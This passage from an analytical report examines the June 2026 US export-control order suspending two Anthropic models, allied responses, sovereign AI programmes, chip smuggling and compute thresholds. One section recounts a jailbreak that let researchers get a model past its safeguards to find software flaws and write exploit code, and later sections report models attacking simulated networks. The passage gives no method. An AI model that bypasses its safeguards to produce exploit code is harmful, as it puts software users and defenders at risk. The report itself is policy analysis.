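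Export law may also explain why the order applied only to foreigners. The government had reportedly first asked Anthropic to withdraw the model from everyone. Christakis, in *The Anthropic episode*, finds no other law that would have let officials force a withdrawal quickly. Emergency economic powers require a threat from abroad, and the Defense Production Act is mainly for directing production. He concludes that the order singled out foreign nationals because it relied on export law, and that it was not a "kill switch" aimed at Europe. France's advisory council on AI, the Conseil de l'IA et du numérique, instead linked the order in *Dependence Day?* to a strategy of technological containment that Washington had so far pursued mainly through chip controls.

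The government's first request supports Christakis's view. The 26 June exemption fits that view less well because it restored access to Mythos 5 for American organisations but not for allied ones.

### The disputed flaw

The letter gave no details of the security concern. The order followed a report by researchers at Amazon, which invests in Anthropic and supplies it with computing power. The researchers had found a jailbreak, a way past Fable 5's safeguards, and used it to get the model to identify several software flaws. In one case the model also wrote code showing how to exploit a flaw.

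David Sacks, the White House's former AI adviser, said the jailbreak could make a cyberweapon work and that Anthropic had refused to fix it or withdraw the model. Bracy's *The global implications of the White House's export controls on Anthropic* reports that a senior official told Politico that export controls were a "last resort" after hours of pleading. Another told Axios that the administration had tried and failed to get a pause, according to Transformer's *Washington made a frontier AI model disappear*. According to other press accounts, the talks ended in a ninety-minute ultimatum.

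Anthropic's *Statement on the US government directive to suspend access to Fable 5* (2026) called the jailbreak narrow and the flaws minor and already known. The company accepted that the government should be able to block unsafe models, but said it should do so through a transparent process set out in law. It also warned that recalling a model over one narrow jailbreak would halt nearly all new releases if the same standard applied to every company. Anthropic later tested other models and found that several weaker ones could identify the same flaws. Every model it tested could write the same exploit code, including its own small Haiku 4.5 and the Chinese open-weight Kimi K2.7.

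Anthropic ran these tests itself and was losing business over the claim they examined, but others broadly supported the results. According to Christakis, the New York Times reported that some of the officials involved later considered the document that had caused the alarm misleading. R Street Institute's *The Fable Fiasco* recounts that a security researcher who reviewed the findings said the Amazon team had asked what "normal defenders would ask AI". Nearly 80 security executives and experts wrote to Lutnick and the national cyber director, Sean Cairncross, asking them to lift the order. They said the models were good at finding flaws but "not uniquely good", and that the order had taken the best tools away from defenders.

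The government did have reason to worry about even a small flaw in Fable 5's safeguards. The model has the abilities of Mythos 5 behind those safeguards, so a flaw could matter more than it would in a weaker model. However, Anthropic says the technique never reached those stronger abilities, and officials have published no evidence that it did.

Some observers suspected a political motive. Anthropic was already fighting the Pentagon in court over a blacklisting, and the defence secretary, Pete Hegseth, publicly celebrated the order. The government reportedly had no plans to restrict other companies' models with similar abilities. These facts don't prove a political motive, but they made the security explanation harder to trust.

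### What the government gained

The order took the models offline three days after their release, whereas the 2025 rule on model weights had required a long regulatory process and never fully took effect. The order also gave officials leverage over Anthropic's safeguards. The company sent technical staff to Washington that weekend and trained a new classifier, a smaller AI system that checks requests and replies. Anthropic says it blocks the reported technique in more than 99 per cent of cases.

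Anthropic also made four commitments:

- It will give government testers earlier access to its most advanced models and their safeguards before a broad release.
- It will promptly tell the government about serious jailbreaks and patterns of misuse.
- It will provide dedicated staff and computing power for joint security research.
- It will work with the government and other companies on a voluntary security standard.

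Lutnick cited "significant progress" in the talks when he announced the exemption on 26 June, according to *Fable's Return and Fallout*. But it is hard to tell how much the order contributed to these terms, because Anthropic had already worked with the government on testing for nearly two years and had let officials examine Fable 5 before its release. Anthropic also says that government researchers tested both the new safeguards and the old ones, which had prompted the emergency, and considered both extremely strong.

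The new classifier flags harmless programming requests more often, and within days of Fable 5's return some users complained that it performed worse. Chatham House's *The US government’s latest U-turn on Anthropic’s Mythos sends mixed signals* (2026) describes the order, the partial exemption and the lifting as repeated reversals. Because the government changed its mind twice in three weeks, foreign customers have little idea what it will do next time.

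### What allied governments said

G7 leaders met in Evian, France, a few days after the shutdown. The French president, Emmanuel Macron, said it was a "good thing" that Washington recognised the dangers of the most advanced models but called its reaction "strictly nationalist", WOKV reported. According to Newsday, he also forcefully urged the United States not to keep the best AI to itself. He proposed giving allies access through "trusted partners", according to Bloomberg's *Macron Seeks Way Around Trump’s Ban on Anthropic’s AI Models* (2026). In the short term, then, he wanted more dependable access to American AI rather than independence from it.

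Canada's prime minister, Mark Carney, said that countries would be at fault if they accepted the situation and failed to diversify. "It is never a good idea to have one option," he told reporters (Fortune, *Canadian Prime Minister Mark Carney warns U.S. restrictions on new Anthropic AI*, 2026). At the summit, India's prime minister, Narendra Modi, also raised the risk of losing access, as *World leaders want American AI* reports. In India, commentators such as Kohli (2026), in *The AI Kill Switch, And Why Sovereign AI Just Became Non-Negotiable*, made the entrepreneurial case for home-grown AI.

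*The shutdown of Anthropic's Mythos model sparks a global scramble* (Nolan, 2026) reports that Kanishka Narayan, the British minister for AI, called AI capability the central question for national security. Al Carns, a former armed forces minister, said British hospitals had been piloting the model. Any such pilot must have been at an early stage, since Fable 5 had been available for only three days. The Netherlands, France and Germany had already moved some public-sector systems off Microsoft before the order.

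### What customers had to do

The models' short time on the market also limited the damage to businesses. Few could have come to depend on Fable 5 in three days, although some had software that automatically switched to Anthropic's newest model. In *AI Company Anthropic Suspends Access to Claude Fable 5, Claude Mythos 5*, the law firm Greenberg Traurig advised clients to find every internal tool that called either model, redirect it and check which foreign employees had been using it.

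Customers who bought access through a cloud company lost it at the same time, because the order applied to Anthropic as the supplier. Woodward and Rogoyski note that most had no contractual remedy, since Anthropic was obeying the law. If the government had withdrawn a model after a year of use, customers would have had to test a replacement in every affected product.

### Sovereign AI before and after the order

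Many politicians responded by calling for sovereign AI, meaning AI that a country can develop or run without another government's permission. This is a national form of hedging. Most of the known programmes began before the order.

| Place | Built or bought by mid-2026 | Planned | Remaining dependence |
|---|---|---|---|
| United Kingdom | Public AI computing capacity increased from about 2 to 21 exaFLOPS in a year | £750 million supercomputer by 2030, and an open-weight national model in late 2026 | American frontier models |
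| European Union | Existing shared supercomputers | Four or five "gigafactories" of about 100,000 chips each | Imported chips |
| United Arab Emirates | Falcon open-weight models, and about $148 billion invested at home and abroad since early 2024 | Five-gigawatt data-centre campus | American chips and export conditions |
| India | Sarvam models for Indian languages, and a supercomputer with Emirati money and American chips | Wider use in public services | Foreign capital and chips |

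Woodward and Rogoyski compiled most of these examples. The British government launched the £500 million investment phase of its Sovereign AI Unit in April. Canada published a national AI strategy the week before the order. The European Commission proposed its Technological Sovereignty Package on 3 June. The package set a target of €422 billion in investment over a decade, but the Commission had not settled who would pay. Nolan reports that only about a tenth of cloud contracts would have to meet the package's strong standard for European control.

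Companies were also preparing for this market. The Canadian developer Cohere had bought Germany's Aleph Alpha earlier in 2026 and was seeking partnerships across the G7, according to The Atlanta Journal-Constitution's *AI executives gather at G7 as Europeans seek checks on American dominance* (2026). France's Mistral was reportedly in talks in mid-June to raise $3.5 billion.

As of December 2026, there is little public evidence that the order caused new spending, although it gave supporters of these programmes a vivid example. Six months is a short time in which to judge, given that Europe took almost 18 years to get from proposing Galileo to offering its first services.

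Spending on sovereign AI doesn't necessarily make a country independent. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a CNAS index in which about 70 per cent of national AI projects had a foreign partner, and four-fifths of those partners were American. A country that replaces an American cloud service with its own data centre full of American chips has moved its dependence to another part of the supply chain, much as the makers of the "ITAR-free" satellite did. It may still gain something, because Washington can switch off a hosted model in hours but can't easily recall chips already sold.

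### Running models and training them

Woodward and Rogoyski argue that smaller states can control how they run AI models but cannot realistically train frontier models. They estimate that a government would spend tens of millions to the low hundreds of millions of dollars to run open-weight or licensed models on its own machines for sensitive public services. Adapting an open-weight model to a national language would cost a few million more, and staff to test and operate the models would add tens of millions a year.

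Frontier training costs far more. A cluster of 100,000 chips alone costs $3 billion to $5 billion and needs 130 to 180 megawatts of power, while Isambard-AI, Britain's main public AI computer, uses about 5 megawatts. The cost of the largest training runs has grown by a factor of about 3.5 a year since 2020, so a state that bought one cluster would soon need a bigger one. It would also need researchers who already work for the leading companies.

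Suppose a country sees a 10 per cent chance (an invented figure) of losing access to foreign models while its equipment is still useful. Spending $100 million on running models makes sense as a hedge if it would prevent at least $1 billion of damage. The training cluster would have to prevent at least $30 billion to $50 billion of damage, even before counting staff pay. Both calculations assume that the domestic model fully replaces the foreign one, which it probably wouldn't.

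A trailing country does benefit as AI development takes less computing. Woodward and Rogoyski cite research finding that better methods halve the computing needed for a given level of performance about every eight months. At that rate, a developer would need an eighth of the original computing to match a two-year-old model. Such a model is good enough for work such as sorting security alerts or reviewing code, but an attacker may by then be using a better one.

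They therefore recommend that organisations use at least two independent suppliers, preferably in different producing countries, and keep an open-weight model ready on domestic machines. They also recommend that governments negotiate guarantees of notice and continued access. A week before the order, the US government had similarly told its national-security agencies to use models from several companies and keep control of their critical systems.

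### Chinese open-weight models as a fallback

Critics said the order would send customers to China. In Politis' *US Curbs on Top AI Models Hand China a Window*, Niels Provos, a former head of security teams at Google and Stripe, said it encouraged companies worldwide to adopt cheaper Chinese open-weight models. William Reinsch, a former head of US export controls, warned more generally in CSIS's *Anthropic and the Export Control Dilemma* that when controls are too strict, buyers switch even to inferior products, and other countries develop better ones.

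But price gives companies a reason to use Chinese models even if they don't fear losing access to American ones. Woodward and Rogoyski cite a survey of founders backed by Y Combinator, an American start-up investor, in which nearly half of responding companies ran most of their production work on open-weight models. The figure covers all open-weight models, not only Chinese ones. Most of these companies used American hosting providers or their own hardware, and American start-ups can buy closed American models at home, so fear of a foreign cutoff is unlikely to be their main motive.

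Rhodium Group's *Fighting Hubris in AI Strategy* (2026) says China promotes cheap open-weight models partly because US export controls limit what it can do in other parts of the industry. If so, the chip controls helped create the alternative that foreign customers might now use to escape American control over models. A rise in the use of Chinese models after June would therefore show an effect of the order only if it was clearly faster than any earlier growth.

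The fallback improved on 16 July, when the Chinese company Moonshot released Kimi K3. British and American government testers then compared it with leading closed models on hacking tasks. Kimi K3 completed a simulated attack on a company network once in ten attempts, while the best closed models succeeded six or seven times. In a separate test with 41 known flaws, it never gained full control of the target program, whereas the strongest closed models did so about 20 times. Kimi K3 would therefore have given a defender who had lost access to Mythos 5 a capable but clearly weaker replacement. Moonshot also recommends at least 64 AI chips to run it, so a small organisation would need much more than the downloaded weights to use it.

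Both producing countries could make this fallback less dependable. According to reports in July, Washington was considering limits on Chinese open-weight models. A group representing start-ups, then a coalition including Microsoft and Nvidia, publicly argued for keeping open models available. Beijing could also stop Chinese developers from releasing their models. Fedasiuk (2026), in *The Looming Closure of China's AI Frontier*, expects that China's most powerful models will not remain freely downloadable. Weights that a country had already stored would still work, but they would fall further behind with each new generation it could not download.

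## What the cases share and where they differ

The Cold War embargo lasted 45 years and led the Soviet Union to build a large service for evading it. The June 2026 order lasted less than three weeks, and most people it affected waited or used another model. The table below compares all nine cases.

| Restricted technology | Ease of copying | Suppliers | Who lost access | Main response | Time taken | Remaining gap |
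|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Advanced technology for the Soviet bloc | Slow, needs skilled engineers and factories | Several allied countries, few makers of each machine | Rival | Theft, diversion and copying | Over two years from the Toshiba contract to machines in use | 4–6 years in microelectronics in 1985, by the Pentagon's estimate |
| Encryption software | Almost free | 805 foreign products by 1999, but few makers of mass-market software | Foreign public and companies | Weak encryption or none, some foreign products | Code spread quickly, most users waited until 2000 | None in the best products, wide in everyday use |
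| Satellite parts and navigation | Slow | Few makers of specialised parts, two navigation systems at first | Allies and China | Substitution and hedging | About 3 years for the "ITAR-free" satellite, almost 18 for Galileo | A few American chips |
| Websites and apps | A VPN restores access | One for Instagram, many for adult sites | The public | VPNs, rival sites or giving up | Often the same day | 47% fewer daily Instagram posters in China, small in Australia |
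| Components for Russia | Hard to copy, easy to resell | Few makers of some chips, many traders | Rival | Diversion, then Chinese products | Two to six months | Sanctioned imports down 27% through 2023, at higher prices |
| AI chips for China, lawful routes | Very slow | One dominant designer | Rival | Altered chips, rental, domestic chips | Weeks for altered chips, years for domestic ones | Lasting shortage |
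| AI chips for China, smuggling | Very slow to copy, easy to resell | One dominant designer, several server makers | Rival | Diversion | Large volumes within about a year of the 2023 rule | Chips cost up to twice the maker's price |
| American AI models in China | Access is easy to share, weights are not | A few leading developers | Rival's companies and public | Relays and distillation | Hours to replace a closed relay | Small for many users, who can't be sure which model they get |
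| Two Anthropic models, June 2026 | Weights stay with the company | One | Everyone, including allies | Waiting or using other models | 19 days until Fable 5 returned | Complete for those two models until then |

The two rows on AI chips concern one policy, and other rows combine restrictions that worked differently, so the cases amount to fewer than nine independent tests. But in these cases, ease of copying is a poor guide to the gap. Encryption software costs almost nothing to copy, yet most foreign users went without strong encryption for years. Russia couldn't copy many of the Western chips in its missiles, but it was buying them again within months.

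### Most parties adapt, but few close the gap

In eight of the nine cases, some of the restricted parties regained much of what they had lost or found a replacement. The exception is the June order, where nobody regained access to the two models until the government gave way.

Some groups in the other cases didn't adapt either. Soviet scientists never got the most powerful supercomputers, and most computer users in the 1990s accepted whatever encryption came with their software. Nearly half of the Beijing students who were given only free access to a tool for bypassing the firewall never activated it. Chen and Yang calculate that Chinese censorship could survive even if many more people had such access, because demand for uncensored news is low and those who read it pass on little to others. Governments and large companies can pay people to work on a replacement, while individuals mostly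 adapt when they already badly want what is restricted.

Those who obtain a restricted technology must also be able to use it. *Hard Then, Harder Now* (2025), a comparison of CoCom with today's controls on China, argues that the Soviet Union fell behind mainly because it could not absorb and spread what it acquired. Managers at one Soviet chemical plant, for example, made British suppliers rewrite an instruction to open a valve so that it specified both hands and three anticlockwise turns. The CoCom embargo probably contributed to the Soviet lag too. In 1978 Maurice Mountain, who ran the Defense Department's export controls, estimated that controls on electronics had contributed to an American lead of two to five years.

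*Hard Then, Harder Now* argues that China is much better than the Soviet Union was at using the technology it obtains. DeepSeek's work with the H800 supports this for software and model design, but China is weaker in manufacturing. The Hudson Institute, a Washington think tank, puts Huawei's 2026 output of AI computing capacity at 1 to 2 per cent of America's, and says Nvidia's leading chips are five to eight times as powerful as Huawei's best.

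The most complete adaptation was in satellite navigation. Europe and China could keep using GPS while they built their own systems, a great advantage of hedging over replacing something already lost. Buyers in the Soviet Union, Russia and China's AI industry, who had already lost access, got a lot of the technology they wanted but still did not have enough.

### Shared channels make access cheaper, but not goods

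Once somebody has found a way round a restriction, other people can often use it. Kreitmeir and Raschky note that guides to reaching ChatGPT appeared online as soon as Italy blocked it. Nearly all of the AI relays that Team Cymru first confirmed ran one of two free programs. A VPN installed to reach Instagram also opens every other blocked site. Precedent can also encourage evasion. Toshiba Machine agreed to supply the Soviets after seeing a French competitor apparently do so without punishment.

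Smugglers of physical goods also share channels, such as the Hong Kong traders who supply Russia and the dealers who probably handle most smuggled AI chips in China. Yet prices haven't fallen. Chinese sellers were still charging Russia a large mark-up in 2025, and the price of an H200 server in China roughly tripled in the year to October 2026.

The cost model helps to explain the difference. More customers reduce only *F*/*N*, each buyer's share of the cost of setting up the channel. That share is most of the cost of a VPN. But somebody still has to buy each server and risk arrest to ship it, and a dealer with few competitors can keep any savings. The claim that evasion builds infrastructure that makes later evasion cheaper therefore holds for network access and software, but the evidence on smuggled goods is against it.

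Substitution can also create shared infrastructure. Anyone with a suitable receiver can use Galileo or BeiDou for free, including in countries that paid for neither. Open-weight models are similarly available to anyone with enough computing power. These substitutes can outlast the restriction, whereas a smuggling route loses its purpose once the goods are legal.

### What each side learns

The targets of a restriction learn from it where they depend on others. After the United States cut off the Chinese telecoms company ZTE in 2018, a Chinese government newspaper, *Science and Technology Daily*, ran a series on 35 technologies that foreign suppliers could withhold. According to CSET, a research centre at Georgetown University, the most acute dependencies were on products dominated by one or a few companies, particularly high-end electronic components and special steels.

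Targets can also learn to use control points of their own. CSIS's *The Hidden Risk of Rising U.S.-PRC Tensions* describes how China has built export controls that mirror the American ones. China's controls seem to have worked at least once. *Hard Then, Harder Now* says the United States allowed sales of the H20 and chip-design software in August 2025, reportedly in return for looser Chinese controls on critical minerals.

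Evasion, in turn, gives the restricting government information about the routes used. In September 2026, Epoch AI's *Geopolitics of AI* reported that China had recorded $3.8 billion of server imports from Malaysia in 2024 and 2025, while Malaysia had recorded only $0.6 billion of exports. In the trade through Kyrgyzstan, the import records were missing instead. Smuggling would explain why the gap was in Malaysia's export records, because exporters had reason to fear the law and importers in China did not. Two months later, the United States began requiring new licences for advanced chips for five countries, including Malaysia, though there is no evidence that this analysis prompted the decision.

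The restricted side learned more than the US government in the cases of satellites, encryption and the June order, and in the lawful trade in AI chips. Allied satellite manufacturers found out which American parts put a whole satellite under US control, while US officials came to know less about what those manufacturers were building. Allies learned a good deal about their dependence from the June order, which involved almost no evasion for Washington to study. Foreign encryption companies learned what to sell against American products. The NSA also gained information about encryption, but from licence applications rather than evasion.

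The restricting side learned more than the restricted side from the Soviet programme, thanks mostly to Vetrov's documents, and from chip smuggling, where one arrest can expose years of shipments. Anthropic learned from relay traffic what its Chinese competitors were trying to build. The Russian case is closer to even, since Ukrainian investigators and customs data revealed many routes, while Russian buyers learned which goods they needed to get from China. Neither side learned much from the blocking of websites, because users already knew what they had lost and the authorities already knew about VPNs.

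Knowing about a weakness isn't enough to remove it. China has known for years that it depends on foreign chipmaking machines but still can't replace the best ones. *Weaponizing Interdependence & Global Value Chains*, a study of the American campaign against Huawei, examines chipmaking equipment and design software because some control points last longer than others.

### Did controls cost the United States its lead?

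James Lewis, who helped to negotiate the Wassenaar Arrangement, argues in CSIS's *The End of Export Controls* and an article for CEPA that controls often push other countries to develop replacements, so American companies lose business and opponents get the technology anyway. His main examples include satellites, encryption and drones. Turkey asked for American drones, was turned down, and built its own industry, whose Bayraktar drones now compete with American ones. He also recalls that limits on processors in the 1990s failed partly because buyers could combine slower chips that needed no licence. *Strategic Stalemates* (Liu and Lee, 2026) likewise concludes that controls often strengthen China's self-reliance and research.

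The usual reply is that AI chips are a different kind of product. *Computing Power and the Governance of Artificial Intelligence* (2024) lists four properties that make them easier to control than data, algorithms or models: large clusters are detectable, sellers can exclude buyers, officials can count the chips, and very few companies can make them. *Why Export Controls Work* (2025), from FDD, a think tank that supports the controls, adds that the controls are meant to raise costs and cause delay, so some leakage is acceptable.

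#### Satellites and encryption

Lewis says in *The End of Export Controls* that American satellite companies lost market share permanently. Figures in Hoffner's *The Myth of “ITAR-Free”* (2020) contradict this for the industry as a whole. The US share of satellite manufacturing revenue was returning to its earlier level by 2009 and reached 69 per cent in 2013, when the strict rules still applied. Moreover, much of the decline had already happened by April 2005, when a Chinese rocket first carried an “ITAR-free” satellite.

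Hoffner's figures appear to include government satellites. Foreign companies had little chance of winning American military orders, so the recovery may be weak evidence about commercial competition. The Space Review reports that Alcatel doubled its market share from about 10 per cent in 1998 to over 20 per cent in 2004, and puts American manufacturers' losses from the rules at $2.5 billion to $6 billion. Some companies clearly lost a lot, but the United States did not lose its lead permanently.

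It is harder to say whether the satellite controls held China back. CSET's *Decoupling in Strategic Technologies* gives a more favourable account of the same history than Lewis does. It finds that the controls hindered rivals for a time because production was concentrated in a few places, but lost much of their effect as the technology became common. Hoffner thinks researchers still need to establish how much the controls slowed China.

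Lewis's account of encryption partly undermines his own argument, because he says that American companies came to dominate internet software once the controls had gone, which means they soon recovered any lead they had lost. It is also unclear how far that lead had slipped. *Doomed to Repeat History?* (Kehl, Wilson and Bankston, 2015) reports that experts in the mid-1990s forecast billions of dollars in losses, but these were projections rather than measured losses. The 1996 government study that Hoffman and colleagues summarise found that American software still dominated world markets.

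He is also wrong that the encryption controls had no effect on their targets, if those include ordinary users. In *The Export of Cryptography in the 20th Century and the 21st*, Diffie and Landau (2005) call export control "remarkably effective" at reducing the use of encryption both abroad and in the United States. They were critics of the policy, which makes the admission somewhat more credible. They also explain why ordinary users mattered to the NSA. Its equipment had a fraction of a second to select messages worth recording. An encrypted message stands out when few people encrypt, but even weak encryption overloads the system when many people use it.

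Encryption also fits poorly with the defenders' distinction. It is what *A Framework for the Private Governance of Frontier Artificial Intelligence* (2025) would call "infinitely replicable software", yet the controls worked on most users for years because a few American companies made the programs people used.

#### Chips, and the machines that make them

The disagreement over chips is limited to controls on finished chips. Lewis accepts that allied limits on chipmaking equipment "set China back years", and recommends selling China chips but not the means of making them.

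So far the evidence on finished chips mostly supports the defenders of the controls. China's self-reliance policy began before the controls, and its factories still can't meet demand. But FDD goes too far in saying that the black market "proves" the controls work. High prices show that chips are scarce, but they don't measure how much capability China has lost. FDD also says that smugglers deliver only small, irregular batches, but the Super Micro indictment has since alleged that $510 million of servers reached China in a few weeks. ChinaTalk's *How Much Compute Does China Have?* puts China's lawful purchases from foreign chipmakers at a little over 460,000 H100-equivalents, which is less than Epoch AI's median estimate for smuggling.

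Lewis's point about combining weaker chips still applies, since Huawei competes with Nvidia this way. Chatham House's *AI export controls are not the best bargaining chip* (2026) goes further, arguing that a policy based on hardware no longer suits AI. That seems inconsistent with how much Chinese companies will pay for hardware. Linking many weaker chips also requires a supply that China doesn't yet have.

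A physical product with few makers can still be hard to control. Few companies could make the milling machines the Soviet Union wanted, but they were in several countries, and some of their governments ignored the sales. During the détente of the 1970s, CoCom members requested thousands of exceptions a year, according to *Hard Then, Harder Now*. Western components for Russia also come from a limited number of manufacturers, who lose track of them after the first sale. Controls work best when there are few makers, their governments cooperate and someone can follow the product to its user. AI chips meet the first condition very well, the second fairly well and the third badly.

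### The purchases that never happened

Purchases that a restriction deters leave no record, so arguments about all these cases rely heavily on visible reactions. Lewis mainly lists controls that provoked a visible reaction, though he mentions that limits on military jet engine designs succeeded. The nine cases above have a similar bias, because researchers can only study restrictions that left court files, leaked customs records or surveys.

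AFSA's *Cold War Insights for Evidence-Driven Tech Competition Today* finds little hard evidence on whether export controls worked, even for the Cold War. A CIA economist recalled that the agency had always doubted that they did, because the allies often failed to join in and the Soviets usually found substitutes within their own bloc.

Nvidia missed out on roughly $12 billion of sales to China in the nine months to October 2025, judging by its accounts. Chips designed for China made up about 15 per cent of the company's sales while it could export them legally, according to Epoch AI. Its revenue from computing products in those nine months was $111 billion, and 15 per cent of that is $16.7 billion. It sold China only $4.6 billion of H20s before the April licence requirement and very little afterwards.

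Some of that demand went to smuggled chips and to computing power that Chinese companies rented abroad. Epoch AI's median estimate is that 280,000 chips were smuggled in 2025, which would be worth $8.4 billion at an assumed $30,000 each. Beijing also discouraged purchases of the H20, so Washington wasn't responsible for the whole shortfall. Nobody can say how much computing power Chinese developers did without.

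If people in the restricted group secretly regain access, researchers who compare them with an unrestricted group will also underestimate the restriction's effect. *Beyond Code* (2025), a separate study of Italy's block on ChatGPT, therefore covered only the first week, before many programmers were likely to have found a way round it. It found that productivity fell by 8.7 per cent, whereas Kreitmeir and Raschky's revised study found that less experienced programmers became more active. The two studies measured output differently, and neither had data on who was still using ChatGPT.

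## How long AI access controls can hold, and proposals to strengthen them

How long an AI access control lasts depends heavily on what it restricts. The chip controls have kept Chinese developers short of computing power for more than four years. A block on a hosted model can fail within hours because relay services replace closed accounts that quickly. By limiting Mythos 5 to selected organisations, Anthropic kept a model with that level of hacking ability and few safeguards out of public hands for about five months, until a Chinese company released a comparable one for anyone to download.

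### Chips

Bogaart, Mantell and Stewart (2026), in *The Epoch Brief*, report that 72 per cent of the world's AI computing power has gone to the United States since 2022 and about 10 per cent to China. New capacity doubles every nine months. If that continued, the chips in use today would make up less than 3 per cent of the world total in four years, which is another reason stockpiling helps only briefly.

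The old chips would still work, however. *Near-Term Verification Methods for AI Chip Exports* (Avellar and Grunewald, 2026) cites a study of 1,056 Nvidia A100s and H100s at an American supercomputing centre, where technicians replaced only about 0.45 per cent a year. So governments can't count on smuggled chips wearing out soon. Whether a few thousand ageing chips matter depends on how much computing it takes to train a dangerous model, and that amount is falling.

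### Model weights and hosted models

If a developer keeps its weights secret and nobody steals them, outsiders have to wait until someone publishes a comparable model. Researchers estimate this wait by taking an open-weight model's test score and finding when a closed model first reached it.

*How Far Behind Are Open-Weight Models?* (Raschka, 2026) measures the lag using a general index of ability. On 3 December 2026, the best open-weight model, Moonshot's Kimi K3.1 Pro, had a score that Anthropic's Claude Fable 5.1 had reached 93 days earlier. The best American open-weight model, Amazon's Ergo, was 177 days behind. The date of measurement matters because the lag grows by a day every day until the next open-weight release. Kimi was only 64 days behind when Moonshot published its weights on 4 November.

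From January to May 2026, the lag averaged four months on Epoch AI's own index. Its *Open-weight models* lists an October 2025 estimate of about three months, so the gap in general ability doesn't seem to be closing.

Open-weight models are further behind in hacking. Barry's *Open-weight AI models are 6-7 months behind on cyber* found in October 2026 that the best of them, Zhipu's GLM-5.3, matched closed models from six to seven months earlier. The UK government's AI Security Institute (AISI), which runs its own tests, put the lag at four to seven months in July 2026, down from six to ten through most of 2025 (*How Far Behind the Frontier are Leading Open Weight Models on Cyber?*).

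The five-month figure for Mythos 5 comes from a direct comparison with Kimi K3.1 Pro. Anthropic gave Mythos 5 to its trusted partners on 9 June, and Moonshot published Kimi K3.1 Pro's weights 148 days later. AISI's *Kimi K3.1 Pro performs comparably to Claude Mythos 5* (2026) reports that the two models did about equally well at attacking three simulated computer networks, and that neither completed the institute's hardest one.

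All these figures compare open-weight models with closed models that customers could already use in some form. Raschka notes that companies may have reached the same scores earlier with private models, so the figures may understate how far behind outsiders are. The largest open-weight models need dozens of chips to run, but Epoch AI found in August 2025 that models small enough for a consumer graphics card matched the best models from a year earlier or less. Restricting a hosted model can therefore keep an ability from a company with a data centre for a few months, and from someone with a home computer for perhaps a year.

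### How fast a computing threshold loses its force

Several laws use the amount of computing in a training run to decide which models to regulate. *Hardware-Level Governance of AI Compute* explains that the European Union's AI Act presumes a general-purpose model poses systemic risk if its training took more than 10²⁵ arithmetic operations. The paper adds that regulators rely on companies to report the figure and cannot check it independently.

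A fixed computing threshold becomes less effective over time because developers learn to train equally good models with less computing. *A Rosetta Stone for AI Benchmarks* (Ho, Denain and colleagues, 2025) put many tests on one scale to compare models that had never taken the same test. It estimated that training efficiency improves about sixfold a year. Other estimates range from threefold to sixtyfold.

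Suppose a dangerous ability takes 10²⁶ operations to train today. About 29,000 H100s could do this in 100 days at 40 per cent of their maximum speed. The table shows how many H100s it would take to train the same ability later.

| Years from now | Operations, if efficiency improves sixfold a year | H100s at threefold | H100s at sixfold | H100s at sixtyfold |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 0 | 10²⁶ | 29,000 | 29,000 | 29,000 |
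| 1 | 1.7 × 10²⁵ | 9,800 | 4,900 | 490 |
| 2 | 2.8 × 10²⁴ | 3,300 | 810 | 8 |
| 3 | 4.6 × 10²³ | 1,100 | 140 | Less than 1 |

At the sixfold rate, a rule with a threshold of 10²⁶ would miss the model within days, because the training run initially needed exactly that amount and would soon need slightly less. After two years the run would need about 810 chips, close to the roughly 760 at which the November 2026 rule on overseas rental applies. Lowering the threshold to 10²⁵ would restore coverage for about 15 months, or 7 to 25 months across the range of estimates. The table's figures depend on past gains continuing and working equally well for small training runs, which may not happen.

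Anthropic has since disclosed that a threshold of 10²⁶ operations already misses strong models. Kaplan (2026), the company's chief science officer, wrote in *Measuring model capabilities for pacing the frontier* on 4 December that most of the Claude models it released in 2026, including some that advanced the frontier, took fewer than 10²⁶ operations to train. His colleague Sam McCandlish said Anthropic had been recommending a threshold of 10²⁵ since June, according to IT之家's *Anthropic称今年多数Claude模型训练算力低于10²⁶FLOPs* (2026) ("Anthropic says most of this year's Claude models used under 10²⁶ FLOPs"). McCandlish expects the lower threshold to affect Anthropic more than most developers, because the company believes it trains more efficiently.

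This worried people who want international agreements based on monitoring large clusters. On the forum LessWrong, the pseudonymous user backslashN (2026) asked in *backslashN's Shortform* whether unmonitored clusters might already be big enough to be dangerous. Another user replied that Kaplan's word "most" leaves room for the largest models, Mythos and Fable, to have used more than 10²⁶. Kaplan's statement therefore weakens the case for that number more than the case for monitoring large clusters.

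Some European researchers have recommended the opposite change, raising the EU's threshold from 10²⁵ to 10²⁶. Developers keep increasing the size of their training runs, so a fixed threshold also covers more and more models that are no longer remarkable. A single number can't solve both problems, so a regulator would have to revise the threshold often or combine it with tests of what models can do.

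OpenAI's chief scientist, Jakub Pachocki, has proposed that companies set shared limits based partly on pretraining loss, and cross each one only once they can understand and monitor their models well enough. Pretraining loss measures how badly a model predicts text after the first stage of training. It tracks a model's ability more directly than the number of operations used in training. But Kaplan notes that it doesn't reflect the second stage, reinforcement learning, in which models gain much of their skill at solving problems and writing code.

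### A lead can last even when a particular ability spreads

Gains in efficiency also help the developers who have the most computing. Suppose one developer has ten times as much as another, and both become six times as efficient each year. After about 15 months, the smaller developer can match what the larger one can do today, but the larger one has improved at the same rate and is still ten times ahead. A control on computing could therefore preserve a lead indefinitely, even though it only delays others in reaching any given ability.

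The lead might even grow. In *Do scale-dependent algorithms cut against a software intelligence explosion?*, Davidson (2026) explains that many new methods help more in large training runs than in small ones. In his invented example, one method makes a small run 1.1 times as efficient and a large run four times as efficient. A developer with few chips would then gain less than sixfold from a year of progress.

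However, the gap between publicly available American and Chinese models is smaller than the difference in computing power would suggest. The United States has received about seven times as much computing power as China since 2022. At sixfold a year, that would put China about 13 months behind, but Kimi K3.1 Pro was three months behind, a gap that corresponds to only 1.6 times as much computing power. This may be partly because Chinese companies rent chips abroad, learn from published research and train on American models' answers. National totals also include chips that serve customers, and American companies may have better models that they haven't released.

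Whether a lead is enough depends on the danger. In computer security it can help a great deal, because a defender with the better model can find and fix flaws before an attacker finds them. If a model could help someone make a biological weapon, a better model elsewhere would matter little. Even in security, the lead is useful only if defenders act on it in time. Bogaart and colleagues report that GLM-5.3, an open-weight model, built working attacks on six versions of Firefox for about $1,000 each, using security fixes that were already public but hadn't yet reached users.

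### Checking where chips are

The simplest proposal for stopping diversion is to verify each chip's location. Advanced chips already contain a unique cryptographic key. A trusted server sends the chip a message, the chip returns a reply signed with its key, and the server measures the delay. Signals in optical fibre travel about 200 kilometres in a millisecond, so the round trip between a server in Singapore and a chip in Hong Kong, roughly 2,600 kilometres away, would take at least about 26 milliseconds. A faster reply would show that the chip was closer than Hong Kong.

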